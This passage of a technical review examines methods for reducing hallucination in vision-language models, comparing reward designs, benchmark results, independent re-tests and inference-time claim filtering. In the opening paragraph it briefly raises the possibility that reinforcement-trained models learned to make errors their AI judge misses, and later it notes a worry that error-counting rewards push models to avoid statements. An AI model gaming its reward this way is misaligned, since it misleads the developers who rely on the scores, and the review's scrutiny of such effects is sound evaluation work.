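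Another reason for caution is that Gemini's and GPT-5.2's hallucination counts agreed less after reinforcement learning. Their correlation was 0.65 for the model before training, but only 0.45 and 0.46 for the two trained models. The developers attribute the drop to the remaining errors being subtler, but it could also occur if the trained models had learned to make errors that Gemini misses. The developers also stopped every run at step 200 because performance declined after that.

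In a side experiment, they had Gemini judge the same captions without the human reference, by splitting each caption into claims and checking them against the image. It found 0.97 hallucinations per caption, compared with 1.52 when it had the reference. If most of the errors found only with the reference were real, even a strong model that checks claims against the image alone misses about a third of the errors it could find if it also had a good description.

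### VCap and imperfect reference captions

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VCap* that a weak reference caption need not hold back a stronger model. Their reward model, a frozen vision-language model, compares the policy model's caption with the reference to find omissions and contradictions. It counts an omission only if the image contains the missing fact, and a contradiction only if the image shows that the policy model is wrong. It then gives scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, with almost no weight on text quality.

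Their argument uses an idealised model. An image contains $N$ facts, and the reference mentions $m$ of them, drawn at random. The policy model's caption states $c$ true facts and $e$ false ones. The probability that it covers everything in the reference, and the probability that none of its errors conflicts with the reference, are

$$P_{\text{comp}}=\binom{c}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m},\qquad P_{\text{corr}}=\binom{N-e}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}.$$

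Here $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items out of $a$. With $N=50$ and $m=10$, raising $c$ from 40 to 45 increases $P_{\text{comp}}$ from 8% to 31%, and cutting $e$ from 4 to 2 increases $P_{\text{corr}}$ from 40% to 64%. A longer reference makes the reward more sensitive to each change, but at any length both values are highest when the caption states every fact and makes no errors.

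The weak point is the assumption that the reference mentions random facts. Captioning models tend to mention large, central objects. A small object in a corner may never appear in any reference, so the reward gives the model no reason to mention it. An invented lamp can also go unpenalized if the reference doesn't describe that part of the room, whereas a checker that examines every claim would at least check whether the lamp is there.

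Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO and removed parts of the reward in turn. Factuality and coverage come from the CapMAS tests. Coverage depends on how many questions about the image one can answer from the caption alone. Precision and recall are the two components of DCScore on DeCapBench.

| Reward | Factuality | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 76.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 55.6 |
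| Full reward | 81.5 | 74.0 | 87.8 | 58.8 |
| Without correctness | 76.0 | 73.3 | 87.0 | 58.6 |
| Without completeness | 81.0 | 72.9 | 87.9 | 55.3 |
| Without the reference caption | 76.3 | 70.2 | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| Without the image | 81.4 | 73.8 | 86.9 | 56.5 |

This is more direct evidence of what a correctness reward does by itself than FeedQuill's ablation. Without the completeness score, precision rose by five points, while recall stayed about where it had been before training. On the CapMAS test, the model's coverage rose slightly.

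The last two rows are more surprising. A reward model given the image but no reference didn't improve factuality, and it lowered both coverage and recall. One given the reference but no image did almost as well as the full system on factuality. Most of the useful information apparently came from comparing two texts. This fits the poor results of whole-answer scoring in RLAIF-V's ablations and in *ClaimDiff-RL*, but it isn't evidence against separate claim checks, which Lu and colleagues didn't test.

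They then had the trained model write new references and repeated the training from the original model. Factuality rose to 86.4 and recall to 60.9, while precision fell to 86.4. Reinforcement learning also worked better than imitation. Fine-tuning the untrained model on the best of eight of its own captions, chosen by the same reward, slightly lowered its average CapMAS score.

People checked the captions that the final model and four larger models wrote for 500 images. They confirmed 4,137 omissions and 494 errors in the final model's captions, compared with 7,997 and 996 in GPT-5.4's. But the final model's captions averaged 1,511 words, about four times as many as GPT-5.4's. Seed 2.0 Pro had similar totals, 4,289 omissions and 442 errors, with only 497 words per caption. A reward for completeness evidently needs a length limit if people are going to read the captions.

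The reward agreed with people's preferences in 61.1% of comparisons between two captions. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but they count ties as agreement, so guessing would score somewhat above 50%.

### Replacing the checks with an embedding

A claim-based reward is slow to compute because every sampled answer has to be split into claims and checked. In *A Glance Is All You Need* (September 2026), Jain, Barkur and colleagues tested a simpler alternative. An embedding model turns the image and the caption into lists of numbers, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the two lists. A caption specific to its image should score higher than a generic one that fits many images.

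They compared this with a FeedQuill-style reward that adds up a judge model's F1 score for the caption's claims, a CLIP score for overall fit, and a measure of word overlap with machine-written references. That reward differs a good deal from the original FeedQuill, which has separate reward models for correctness and quantity and no reward for matching a reference's words. The policy models were 7B Qwen models, tested on 400 images with detailed human descriptions. GPT-4o judged precision, and recall was the share of questions about the image that could be answered from the caption.

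| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.788 | 0.600 | 0.682 | 348 |
| FeedQuill-style reward, PPO | 0.797 | 0.597 | 0.682 | 164 |
| Embedding reward, GRPO | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.695 | 133 |
| Embedding as a direct training target | 0.849 | 0.599 | 0.702 | 115 |

The last method, which isn't reinforcement learning, adjusts the policy model's internal representation of an image to match the embedding, without sampling any captions. It used an open embedding model from the Qwen family, while the embedding reward used Google's Gemini Embedding 2.

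Recall was nearly the same for every method, although the captions ranged from 115 to 348 words. Much of the untrained model's text was summary and speculation, so cutting it did not measurably reduce coverage. Shorter captions can therefore cover just as much of the image, and a drop in length alone is weak evidence that a reward has made a model too cautious.

The embedding reward did better than the claim-based one, but the comparison doesn't show which kind is better in general. The claim-based reward was only one of three terms, and Jain and colleagues tested a single version of it. They suggest that judge models are an unreliable basis for rewards, citing evidence that such models accept nearly all valid outputs but flag fewer than a quarter of invalid ones. That criticism also applies to their own precision figures, which come from a judge model.

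An embedding reward has a different weakness, since its single similarity score doesn't identify which statement is wrong. Both models trained with embedding rewards described a driftwood sculpture of a moose in detail but called it a deer.

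## Benchmarks before and after training, and re-tests by other groups

The ablation experiments changed one part of RLAIF-V at a time. For their main results, Yu and colleagues ran the complete method for four rounds on both LLaVA 1.5 7B, with the 34B checker, and OmniLMM 12B, which checked itself. The table compares both models with GPT-4V. Lower numbers are better in the first four rows, and higher numbers in the rest.

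| Benchmark | LLaVA 1.5 7B | After RLAIF-V | OmniLMM 12B | After RLAIF-V | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with an invented object (%) | 54.5 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| Object HalBench, invented share of mentioned objects (%) | 27.8 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination (%) | 67.1 | 44.5 | 52.7 | 35.6 | 45.9 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | 63.5 | 32.3 | 36.5 | 32.3 | 28.1 |
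| MMHal-Bench, score | 1.86 | 2.95 | 3.06 | 3.15 | 3.49 |
| AMBER, accuracy on yes/no questions (%) | 73.5 | 76.8 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.4 |
| RefoMB, trustworthiness win rate (%) | 36.9 | 47.2 | 44.7 | 58.1 | 50.0 |
| RefoMB, overall win rate (%) | 16.2 | 22.5 | 18.5 | 28.3 | 50.0 |
| MMStar, accuracy (%) | 33.3 | 35.4 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |

MMHal-Bench scores run from 0 to 6. MMStar tests general visual skills with 1,500 questions. The RefoMB figures come from its development set of 99 instructions. All results are for single answers; choosing the best of several samples lowers some of the hallucination rates further.

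### What the headline percentages mean

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues report that RLAIF-V reduced the 7B model's object hallucination by 80.7% and its overall hallucination by 33.7%. The first figure comes from the answer-level rate on Object HalBench and the second from MHumanEval:

$$\frac{54.5-10.5}{54.5}=80.7\%,\qquad \frac{67.1-44.5}{67.1}=33.7\%$$

The same calculation gives 76.8% and 32.4% for the 12B model.

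The two models had similar relative reductions in hallucination on Object HalBench, but the 7B model improved by 44.0 percentage points and the 12B model by only 14.9, because the 12B model started with a lower hallucination rate. The first version of the paper gave a lower baseline for OmniLMM, which made its relative reduction smaller.

The 7B model's hallucination rate fell by 81% on Object HalBench but by only 34% on MHumanEval. Of its 146 MHumanEval answers, people found a hallucination in 98 before training and 65 after. For the 12B model, the number fell from 77 to 52, so even the better model still made an error in more than a third of its answers. Some of the remaining errors must be of kinds that Object HalBench ignores, such as wrong colours, positions or numbers.

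On MMHal-Bench, the self-checked model hardly improved. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 35 of its 96 answers before training and 31 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 7B model answered 76.8% of AMBER's 14,216 yes/no questions correctly. This was more than before training but surprisingly less than the roughly 80% reached by models in the ablation experiments that used the same checker and scoring rule. With that many questions, the gap isn't noise. The ablation models were trained on different instructions and probably for less time. Longer training may have improved the 7B model's descriptions but made its short answers somewhat less accurate.

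### Whether the models surpass GPT-4V

The paper's title claims "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness". Yu and colleagues base this on the 12B model, which beat GPT-4V on four of the five hallucination benchmarks, though some of those wins are more convincing than others.

The 12B model's clearest lead over GPT-4V is on Object HalBench. The reported rates mean that about 14 of the 12B model's 300 answers included an invented object, compared with about 41 of GPT-4V's. But other open models of the time also beat GPT-4V on this test. LLaVA-NeXT 34B had a rate of 12.6%, and Yao and colleagues measured 11.4% for DeepSeek-VL-7B.

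The 4.6-point lead over GPT-4V on AMBER is also too large to be due to chance, but OmniLMM already led by 3.1 points before the training.

The MHumanEval result is less certain. People found hallucinations in 52 of the 12B model's answers and 67 of GPT-4V's. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 7% of the time.

RefoMB gives the weakest support. The 12B model's trustworthiness win rate, where 50% would be a draw, was 58.1% on the development set but only 54.8% on the larger test set. Pooling the two sets gives 55.7%, with a margin of error of about five points.

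The exception is MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4V scored 3.49 and the 12B model scored 3.15. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 27 of GPT-4V's answers and 31 of the 12B model's. The difference in hallucinations is small, but the reversal from MHumanEval is odd because two-thirds of MHumanEval's prompts come from MMHal-Bench. Either the 12B model's advantage on MHumanEval comes mainly from the other third, which asks for long descriptions, or people and GPT-4 judged answers to the shared prompts differently.

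GPT-4V was also much more useful overall. When GPT-4 judged helpfulness as well as hallucinations, the 12B model's win rate against it was only 28.3% on the development set and 25.9% on the test set. GPT-4V also led by 9.5 points on MMStar.

MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a later model trained with the same method, had similarly mixed results. On Object HalBench, 10.3% of its descriptions mentioned objects that weren't in the image, a lower rate than GPT-4V's. But on DeCapBench, which also measures coverage, it scored 36.4 and GPT-4V scored 48.5 in tests by Ye and colleagues.

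The title's claim doesn't extend to the 7B model. It was about level with GPT-4V on MHumanEval, with 65 hallucinated answers to GPT-4V's 67, and its lead on Object HalBench was within the margin of error. It was behind GPT-4V on AMBER, MMHal-Bench and RefoMB. It invented fewer objects than its checker, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, and people found hallucinations in fewer of its answers. But it was still less capable than the checker, scoring 35.4 on MMStar against 51.6.

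### How noisy the task scores are

Yu and colleagues also divide the RefoMB results into eight kinds of task. Some of the groups are very small. Text reading has 11 instructions in the development set and 28 in the test set, so a single verdict can move the score by nine points in the first and almost four in the second. These are the overall win rates for that task:

| Model and set | Before RLAIF-V | After RLAIF-V |
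|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, development | 4.6 | 18.2 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, test | 19.6 | 17.9 |
| OmniLMM 12B, development | 19.7 | 4.6 |
| OmniLMM 12B, test | 14.3 | 16.7 |

The development set gives almost no evidence of how training affected text reading, because each model's score changed by the equivalent of fewer than two wins. On that set, LLaVA 1.5's score quadrupled and OmniLMM's dropped sharply. On the test set, LLaVA 1.5's score fell slightly and OmniLMM's rose slightly.

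Results are more consistent in the larger groups of instructions. Fine-grained perception, which covers details such as objects and colours, has 24 instructions in the development set and 61 in the test set, and both models' trustworthiness improved by 10 to 20 points in both sets. Logical reasoning is the smallest group, with three instructions in the development set and eight in the test set.

### Re-tests of the 7B model

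Two other groups have tested RLAIF-V on LLaVA 1.5 7B. Both were presenting rival methods, so they had little reason to get the best possible results from it.

| Test | Before | After | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with an invented object (%) | 52.7 | 7.8 | Peng and colleagues |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | 35.5 | 15.7 | Peng and colleagues |
| HallusionBench, accuracy (%) | 46.86 | 35.43 | Peng and colleagues |
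| VQAv2, accuracy (%) | 78.5 | 75.2 | Peng and colleagues |
| TextVQA, accuracy (%) | 58.2 | 55.1 | Peng and colleagues |
| ScienceQA, accuracy (%) | 66.8 | 68.2 | Peng and colleagues |
| MM-Vet, score | 31.0 | 29.9 | Peng and colleagues |
| CHAIR$_s$ (%) | 47.8 | 8.5 | Ye and colleagues |
| mmHal-V, score | 1.85 | 2.59 | Ye and colleagues |
| MMBench, score | 64.8 | 62.7 | Ye and colleagues |
| MMStar, score | 33.1 | 34.7 | Ye and colleagues |
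| VizWiz, score | 50.0 | 50.9 | Ye and colleagues |
| LLaVA-Bench, score | 65.3 | 76.0 | Ye and colleagues |
| DeCapBench, score | 24.5 | 28.2 | Ye and colleagues |

The re-tests used different setups. Peng and colleagues, who developed SENTINEL, probably tested the published model, because they describe RLAIF-V's training as four rounds of four passes each, which matches the original. Ye and colleagues, who developed FeedQuill, trained LLaVA 1.5 themselves on the public RLAIF-V dataset. That dataset has more than 80,000 pairs, but four rounds with one model produce at most 32,000, so it must include pairs from other runs or models. Ye and colleagues therefore tested the dataset more than the original procedure.

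Both groups confirm the main finding that invented objects became much rarer. The re-tested rate of 7.8 on Object HalBench is close enough to the original 10.5 that chance could explain the difference. The results on AMBER's descriptions are useful because Yu and colleagues reported only the yes/no part. Neither group gives AMBER's Cover score for this model, so the table doesn't show directly whether the model's descriptions became less complete.

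Ye and colleagues argue that judging answers by their number of errors may encourage a model to avoid making statements, or to make correct but irrelevant ones, but their own results give little sign of this. The model's score rose by 3.7 points on DeCapBench, which penalizes missing details, and by 10.7 points on LLaVA-Bench, as much as with FeedQuill's own pairs. The filter on answer length may have helped, or the model may have gained more in accuracy than it lost in coverage.

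The groups disagree more about side effects. Yu and colleagues write that RLAIF-V improves trustworthiness "without sacrificing the performance of other tasks", and the increase on MMStar supports this. Ye and colleagues also found a small increase on MMStar, but a loss of 2.1 points on MMBench, another broad test. Peng and colleagues found losses of about three points on both VQAv2 and TextVQA. These two losses are unlikely to be noise because both tests have thousands of questions.

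Scores on VQAv2 and TextVQA fell after RLAIF-V training, even though some of the training instructions came from those datasets. A change in answer format could explain the drop. Both tests are graded by matching a word or short phrase to the answers people gave, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences may lose credit for correct answers. Scores on ScienceQA, which is multiple-choice, rose. Regrading the VQAv2 and TextVQA answers by meaning would show how much real ability the model lost.

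The most striking result is the fall on HallusionBench, where LLaVA 1.5 answered 529 of the 1,129 questions correctly before training and 400 after. Guessing would get about half of these yes/no questions right. The model scored below that even before training, so its score was weak evidence of how well it understood the images. To fall as low as 35%, a model must either favour the wrong answer on many questions or give replies that the grader can't read as yes or no. The drop is evidence that the model's answering habits changed, but it doesn't show that the model began to see things that aren't there.

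Peng and colleagues also report similar losses for TPO, a method that replaces parts of an answer with better or worse alternatives from the same model. Its HallusionBench accuracy was 40.12, and it lost about three points on both VQAv2 and TextVQA. SENTINEL also learns from the model's own text but kept its scores, so using that text is probably not the cause of the losses. The amount of training may matter more, since SENTINEL makes only one pass through its pairs while RLAIF-V makes four in each of four rounds, but no experiment has separated these explanations.

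The MM-Vet results are harder to interpret. RLAIF-V's overall score fell by 1.1 points, but four of the six skills the benchmark tests improved slightly, including text reading and spatial awareness. Recognition and maths got worse.

A third comparison uses the newer Qwen2-VL-7B. *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (2025), a study of a rival training method, reports that the model scores 50.2 on HallusionBench after training with RLAIF-V. If the training had lowered its score by 11 points, the model would have started above 61, higher than GPT-4o's 57.0. That is very unlikely for a 7B model of that generation, so the 11-point drop on HallusionBench probably isn't a general effect of RLAIF-V.

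Comparisons across papers can also mix models of different sizes. Peng and colleagues list a rate of 12.2 for RLHF-V. This figure almost certainly comes from a larger base model, because all four numbers in that row are identical to those Yu and colleagues report for a 13B model.

### Use in the MiniCPM-V models

The clearest test of RLAIF-V in a released model comes from Yao and colleagues. They compared MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 with and without its RLAIF-V stage:

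| Test | Without RLAIF-V | With RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with an invented object (%) | 13.1 | 10.3 |
| Object HalBench, invented share of mentioned objects (%) | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| OpenCompass, average of several general tests | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| MME | 2,039.8 | 2,024.6 |
| MMMU | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| MathVista | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 85.4 | 86.7 |

The rate of invented objects fell by 21%, far less than the 77% to 81% in the original experiments. On 300 answers, the improvement is about eight answers, which could be due to chance. The effect was probably smaller because the model already hallucinated about as rarely as GPT-4V before this stage, so it had fewer obvious mistakes to correct, and because the developers used only 6,000 preference pairs.

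The general scores, however, hardly changed, so the losses Peng and colleagues found in LLaVA 1.5 are not inevitable, at least with this amount of training. A developer can add a short RLAIF-V stage with little loss of other abilities, but the gain will probably be modest if the model is already good.

The series as a whole improved much more. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 21.6 for MiniCPM-V 1.0 to 14.5 for version 2.0 and 10.3 for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Only the later two models had an RLAIF-V stage, but the developers also raised the image resolution, extended the earlier training and, for the last model, switched to a larger language model. Based on the direct comparison, RLAIF-V can account for at most 2.8 points of the final model's 11.3-point improvement.

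In September 2025, Yu and colleagues reported on MiniCPM-V 4.5, which uses RLAIF-V for images and video. They credit this stage with the model's low hallucination rates, but their ablation experiments test other parts of the design, such as video compression and the mix of short and long reasoning. The size of RLAIF-V's contribution is therefore unknown.

*MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later 9B model in the family that can watch, listen and speak at the same time. The model's image data build on those of MiniCPM-V 4.5, and the paper lists low hallucination as one of the strengths the model keeps.

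Other researchers have reused the public dataset for different purposes, and its pairs have evidently remained useful even for models unlike the ones that wrote the answers. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) aims to reduce hallucination in models that reason at length before they answer. It builds its training data from 20,000 pairs sampled from the RLAIF-V dataset, and hides 30% of the visual input to produce answers with more hallucinations. It also adapts RLAIF-V as a baseline, because its developers knew of no earlier method for such models.

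### How newer open models score

The MiniCPM-V 4.5 report compares several strong open models from 2025 on three of the benchmarks:

| Model | Object HalBench, answers with an invented object (%) | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | MMHal-Bench, score | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5, 8B | 9.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 61.2 |
| GLM-4.1V, 9B | 12.3 | 22.9 | 4.6 | 63.2 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 11.3 | 24.3 | 4.2 | 49.9 |
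| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 13.7 | 31.6 | 4.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 17.0 | 38.2 | 4.2 | 54.6 |

MiniCPM-V 4.5 did best on Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench, but it beat the next model by about six answers out of 300 on the first and three or four out of 96 on the second. It also reasoned at length before answering, like GLM-4.1V but unlike the Qwen models. The MiniCPM developers ran the other models on these two benchmarks themselves. Their figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Object HalBench is close to the 15.0 that Peng and colleagues measured.

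All five models scored above GPT-4V's 3.49 on MMHal-Bench, but on Object HalBench none had a rate as low as the 4.5 of the 12B RLAIF-V model from 2024, and the largest model did worst. The newer models are much more capable in general, so Object HalBench doesn't track overall progress. A more detailed description gives a model more chances to mention an absent object, and the answer-level rate counts an answer as a failure if it mentions even one. Training aimed at invented objects can therefore lower the rate more than about a year of general improvement does, without making the model better at anything else.

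Small models have also caught up on some tests. MiniCPM-V 4.6, from May 2026, has 1.3 billion parameters. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V-4.6* (2026), the developers' description of the model, reports that it matches the larger Qwen3.5 2B on HallusionBench and several other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found it weak at avoiding hallucinations on AA-Omniscience, but that test measures factual knowledge. A model can describe pictures accurately and still invent facts, and checking claims against an image does little to prevent that.

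The older benchmarks remain in use. *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) uses POPE and MMHal-Bench to test a method for reducing overconfident hallucinations. MMHal-Bench can still distinguish a poor model from a good one, but it has only 96 questions, and the best models in the table now differ by a few answers.

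## Experiments at inference time: choosing among answers and removing claims

Claim checks can also improve a model's answers after training. A developer can have the model write several answers and show the user only the best one, or have it write one answer and delete the claims that fail a check. Some of these methods rank answers with a reward that the model learned from claim checks during training, so they need no new checks. Others check the claims in every new answer, which takes more computation.

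### A reward that comes with DPO

In best-of-N selection, the model samples $N$ answers to the same prompt, a scoring rule rates them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. RLAIF-V's scoring rule uses the log ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the reference model's, which acts as a reward after DPO training. An answer $y$ is a sequence of $T$ tokens, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities, so the log ratio becomes a sum:

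$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. If training made the model less likely to invent lamps, the token "lamp" has a negative log ratio when the picture has no lamp, which lowers the answer's score. Scoring requires no splitter or checker, only one pass over the answer by the trained model and one by the reference model.

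The sum depends on length as well as accuracy. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and most tokens have a log ratio slightly below zero, which can happen when a different model wrote the answers. Consider two accurate descriptions of the mug and the laptop. The short one has 10 tokens with an average log ratio of −0.05, so its reward is −0.05. The long one has 30 tokens with an average of −0.03, so its reward is −0.09. The short description gets the higher reward, even though the long one has a higher average log ratio.

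Yu and colleagues therefore divide the reward by $T$. The short description now scores −0.005 and the long one −0.003, so the long one ranks higher. They tested this by choosing the best of 64 answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B, using rewards from RLAIF-V 12B. The chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples without the division and 3.9 words longer with it.

Averaging has a drawback too, because a long answer can dilute a mistake with safe text. If "lamp" has a log ratio of −3, it lowers the average by 0.3 in a 10-token answer but by only 0.05 in a 60-token one. Similar dilution can occur when the score is the proportion of rejected claims.

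When a model scores its own answers, the bias may reverse and favour long ones. On average, a model gives its own samples at least as much probability as any other model would, so the log ratios tend to be positive and a plain sum tends to grow with length. The word counts from LLaVA 1.5 don't cover this case.

### What choosing among answers achieved

For the main results, Yu and colleagues used each RLAIF-V model to select among its own answers. To keep evaluation manageable, they sampled 32 answers per prompt from the 7B model and 16 from the 12B model.

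| Benchmark | 7B, one answer | 7B, best of 32 | 12B, one answer | 12B, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with an invented object (%) | 10.5 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination (%) | 44.5 | 39.7 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | 32.3 | 28.1 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| MMHal-Bench, score | 2.95 | 3.07 | 3.15 | 3.44 |
| RefoMB test set, trustworthiness win rate (%) | 44.4 | 48.7 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
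| RefoMB test set, overall win rate (%) | 18.2 | 18.8 | 25.9 | 25.2 |

Almost every measure of hallucination improved, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. On MHumanEval, the number of answers with a hallucination fell from 65 to 58 for the 7B model and from 52 to 43 for the 12B model. Either change on its own could be due to chance. The 12B model had little room to improve on Object HalBench.

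Selection also took the 12B model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench below GPT-4V's 28.1%, but GPT-4V had only one attempt at each question.

The RefoMB results are less encouraging. The 12B model's trustworthiness win rate rose by 4.8 points on the development set but by only 2.1 on the larger test set, well within the margin of error. The overall win rate, which includes helpfulness, hardly changed for either model. This is consistent with the reward being based on claim checks that counted errors but did not measure usefulness.

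The reward also works on answers from other models. With RLAIF-V 12B as the judge, Yu and colleagues reduced hallucination in LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. The reward did clearly better than choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text, whether they calculated perplexity with RLAIF-V 12B or the original OmniLMM. The change that training made to the probabilities is therefore a better guide than a good model's probabilities alone.

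### Choosing one sentence at a time

A long description is hard to get right in a single sample. Suppose it has five sentences, each with an independent 60% chance of being correct, and a perfect judge chooses among the candidates. A single sample is entirely correct 8% of the time, and the best of 30 samples is entirely correct 91% of the time. If the judge instead picks the best of five candidates for each sentence, the description is entirely correct 95% of the time, and the model generates a sixth as much text as it would for 30 full samples.

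Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, found a similar advantage in practice. With their method, MRGD, five candidates per sentence led to fewer invented objects than choosing among 30 whole answers. MRGD scores each candidate with

$$s=w\,r_{\text{hal}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{rec}}.$$

The term $r_{\text{hal}}$ comes from a small vision-language model that they trained on preference pairs to penalise hallucination. For $r_{\text{rec}}$, an object detector lists the objects in the image, and the reward is the share of them that the description mentions. The user can change the weight $w$ without retraining anything. These are the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B on 5,000 COCO images, with 30 candidates per sentence:

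| Setting | Invented share of mentioned objects (%) | Descriptions with an invented object (%) | Real objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 15.1 | 48.9 | 81.3 |
| $w=1$ | 4.5 | 18.2 | 76.0 |
| $w=0.5$ | 5.3 | 22.5 | 78.6 |
| $w=0.25$ | 7.7 | 32.6 | 81.6 |
| $w=0$ | 24.2 | 73.4 | 85.2 |

At $w=0.25$, the invented share fell by half with no loss of coverage, so selection does not have to make descriptions less complete. However, the best weight depends on the images. On AMBER, $w=1$ already gave slightly higher coverage than ordinary decoding.

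Mañas and colleagues also added the 83,000 pairs of the RLAIF-V dataset to the training data for $r_{\text{hal}}$. With $w=0.5$, the invented share rose from 5.3% to 7.8%. Ye and colleagues had already found that a reward model trained on these pairs did no better than chance on human corrections. Pairs from one model under one prompt may work for DPO but be too similar, or too often mislabelled, to train a separate reward model.

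Ordinary decoding took 1.4 seconds per image on an A100 processor, compared with 6.8 seconds for 10 candidates and 14.8 seconds for 30. The time grows more slowly than the amount of text generated because the processor generates the candidates in parallel.

### Checking sentences during generation

Before settling on training, SENTINEL's developers tested an object detector during generation. LLaVA 1.5 7B wrote five candidates for the next sentence, a parser extracted the objects, and Grounding DINO looked for them in the image. The system kept a candidate without invented objects and continued from there. This lowered the answer-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7 to 33.5 and the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 35.5% to 26.8%.

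When Peng and colleagues used the same detector alone to label training pairs, the Object HalBench rate fell to 14.3. Training may do better because the model learns from thousands of comparisons, while selection can only choose among five sentences, all of which may be wrong. Peng and colleagues moved the check to training mainly because sampling the extra sentences slowed down every answer, whereas the trained model writes at its original speed.

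Other methods don't use the extra sentences. *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a system that finds the object words among the likely next tokens, uses CLIP to compare "a photo of" each one with the image, and adjusts their probabilities accordingly. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) trains the model to detect doubtful passages as it writes, then has it go back and resample them. The training set has more than 1.3 million partly synthetic examples, so most of the work again comes before deployment.

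Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, need neither a checker nor training. Their method, EGVCA, treats each sentence $c$ of a finished answer as a claim and measures how much the image $I$ raises its probability compared with a blank input $I_0$:

$$E(c)=\frac{1}{|c|}\Big[\log p(c\mid I,x,h)-\log p(c\mid I_0,x,h)\Big]$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $h$ is the text before it. If the model would mention a fork after a plate of broccoli even without seeing the picture, $E$ is close to zero. EGVCA always keeps the opening sentence and cuts the answer off at the first later sentence whose $E$ falls below a threshold.

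On LLaVA 1.5 7B, this halved the share of descriptions with an invented object, from 21.9% to 10.9%. But the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell only from 7.1% to 5.8%, which suggests that much of the gain came from shorter descriptions. Han and colleagues measured caption quality mainly by overlap with COCO's reference captions. Those captions are short, so overlap with them is a poor test of whether the shorter descriptions lost useful detail.

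### Removing claims from a finished answer

Deleting individual claims removes less text than cutting off the rest of an answer. *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (2025) describes a system that splits an answer into atomic claims, asks the same vision-language model about each claim in several wordings, and has a language model revise the answer to match the replies. Varying the wording makes the verdict less dependent on phrasing, but it doesn't help if the model misperceives the image.

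SSAV checks each object with a detector, using four wordings per object, and deletes the phrase for an unsupported object or replaces it with something neutral. Ren and colleagues compared this with deleting phrases at random and concluded that shorter captions alone don't explain the improvement. However, on POPE's random questions, where the absent objects are easiest to rule out, SSAV lowered LLaVA 1.5's accuracy from 90.3% to 88.5%. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to real objects for which the detector found only weak support.

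None of these methods tells the user how many errors remain. IntroConformal, from Atabuzzaman and colleagues, adds a statistical guarantee. After a splitter has divided the answer into claims, the model that wrote it receives each claim with the image and a question about whether the claim is true. The score is

$$S(c)=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}(c)}{p_{\text{yes}}(c)+p_{\text{no}}(c)},$$

and the system keeps only claims that reach a threshold $\lambda$. It chooses $\lambda$ on a calibration set of 400 images whose claims already have labels:

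1. For each possible threshold, it computes the share of false claims among those kept in each answer, and averages this over the 400 answers. An answer that loses all its claims counts as having no errors.
2. It adds a safety margin for the limited sample. With 400 answers and a 10% risk of failure, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(10)/800}\approx0.054$.
3. It picks the lowest threshold at which the total is no more than 0.10, which means an average of at most 4.6% false claims in the calibration set.

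Trying up to 20,000 thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the guaranteed limit on the expected share of false claims among those kept is 17% rather than 10%. This limit holds with at least 90% probability.

This guarantee holds only if new images and prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration set and the model does not change. An updated model needs a new calibration. The guarantee applies to the average over answers, so a single answer may contain more errors. A claim counts as false if the labels mark it false, and GPT-4o produced the labels for the COCO images. If the labels systematically miss a kind of error, the threshold will be too low and the guarantee will not cover that error.

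On 100 new COCO images, the error rates were far below 17%, but the filter removed many true claims:

| Model | False claims among those kept (%) | Answers that lost every claim (%) | False claims removed (%) | Removed claims that were false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 5.4 | 25 | 97.4 | 41.4 |
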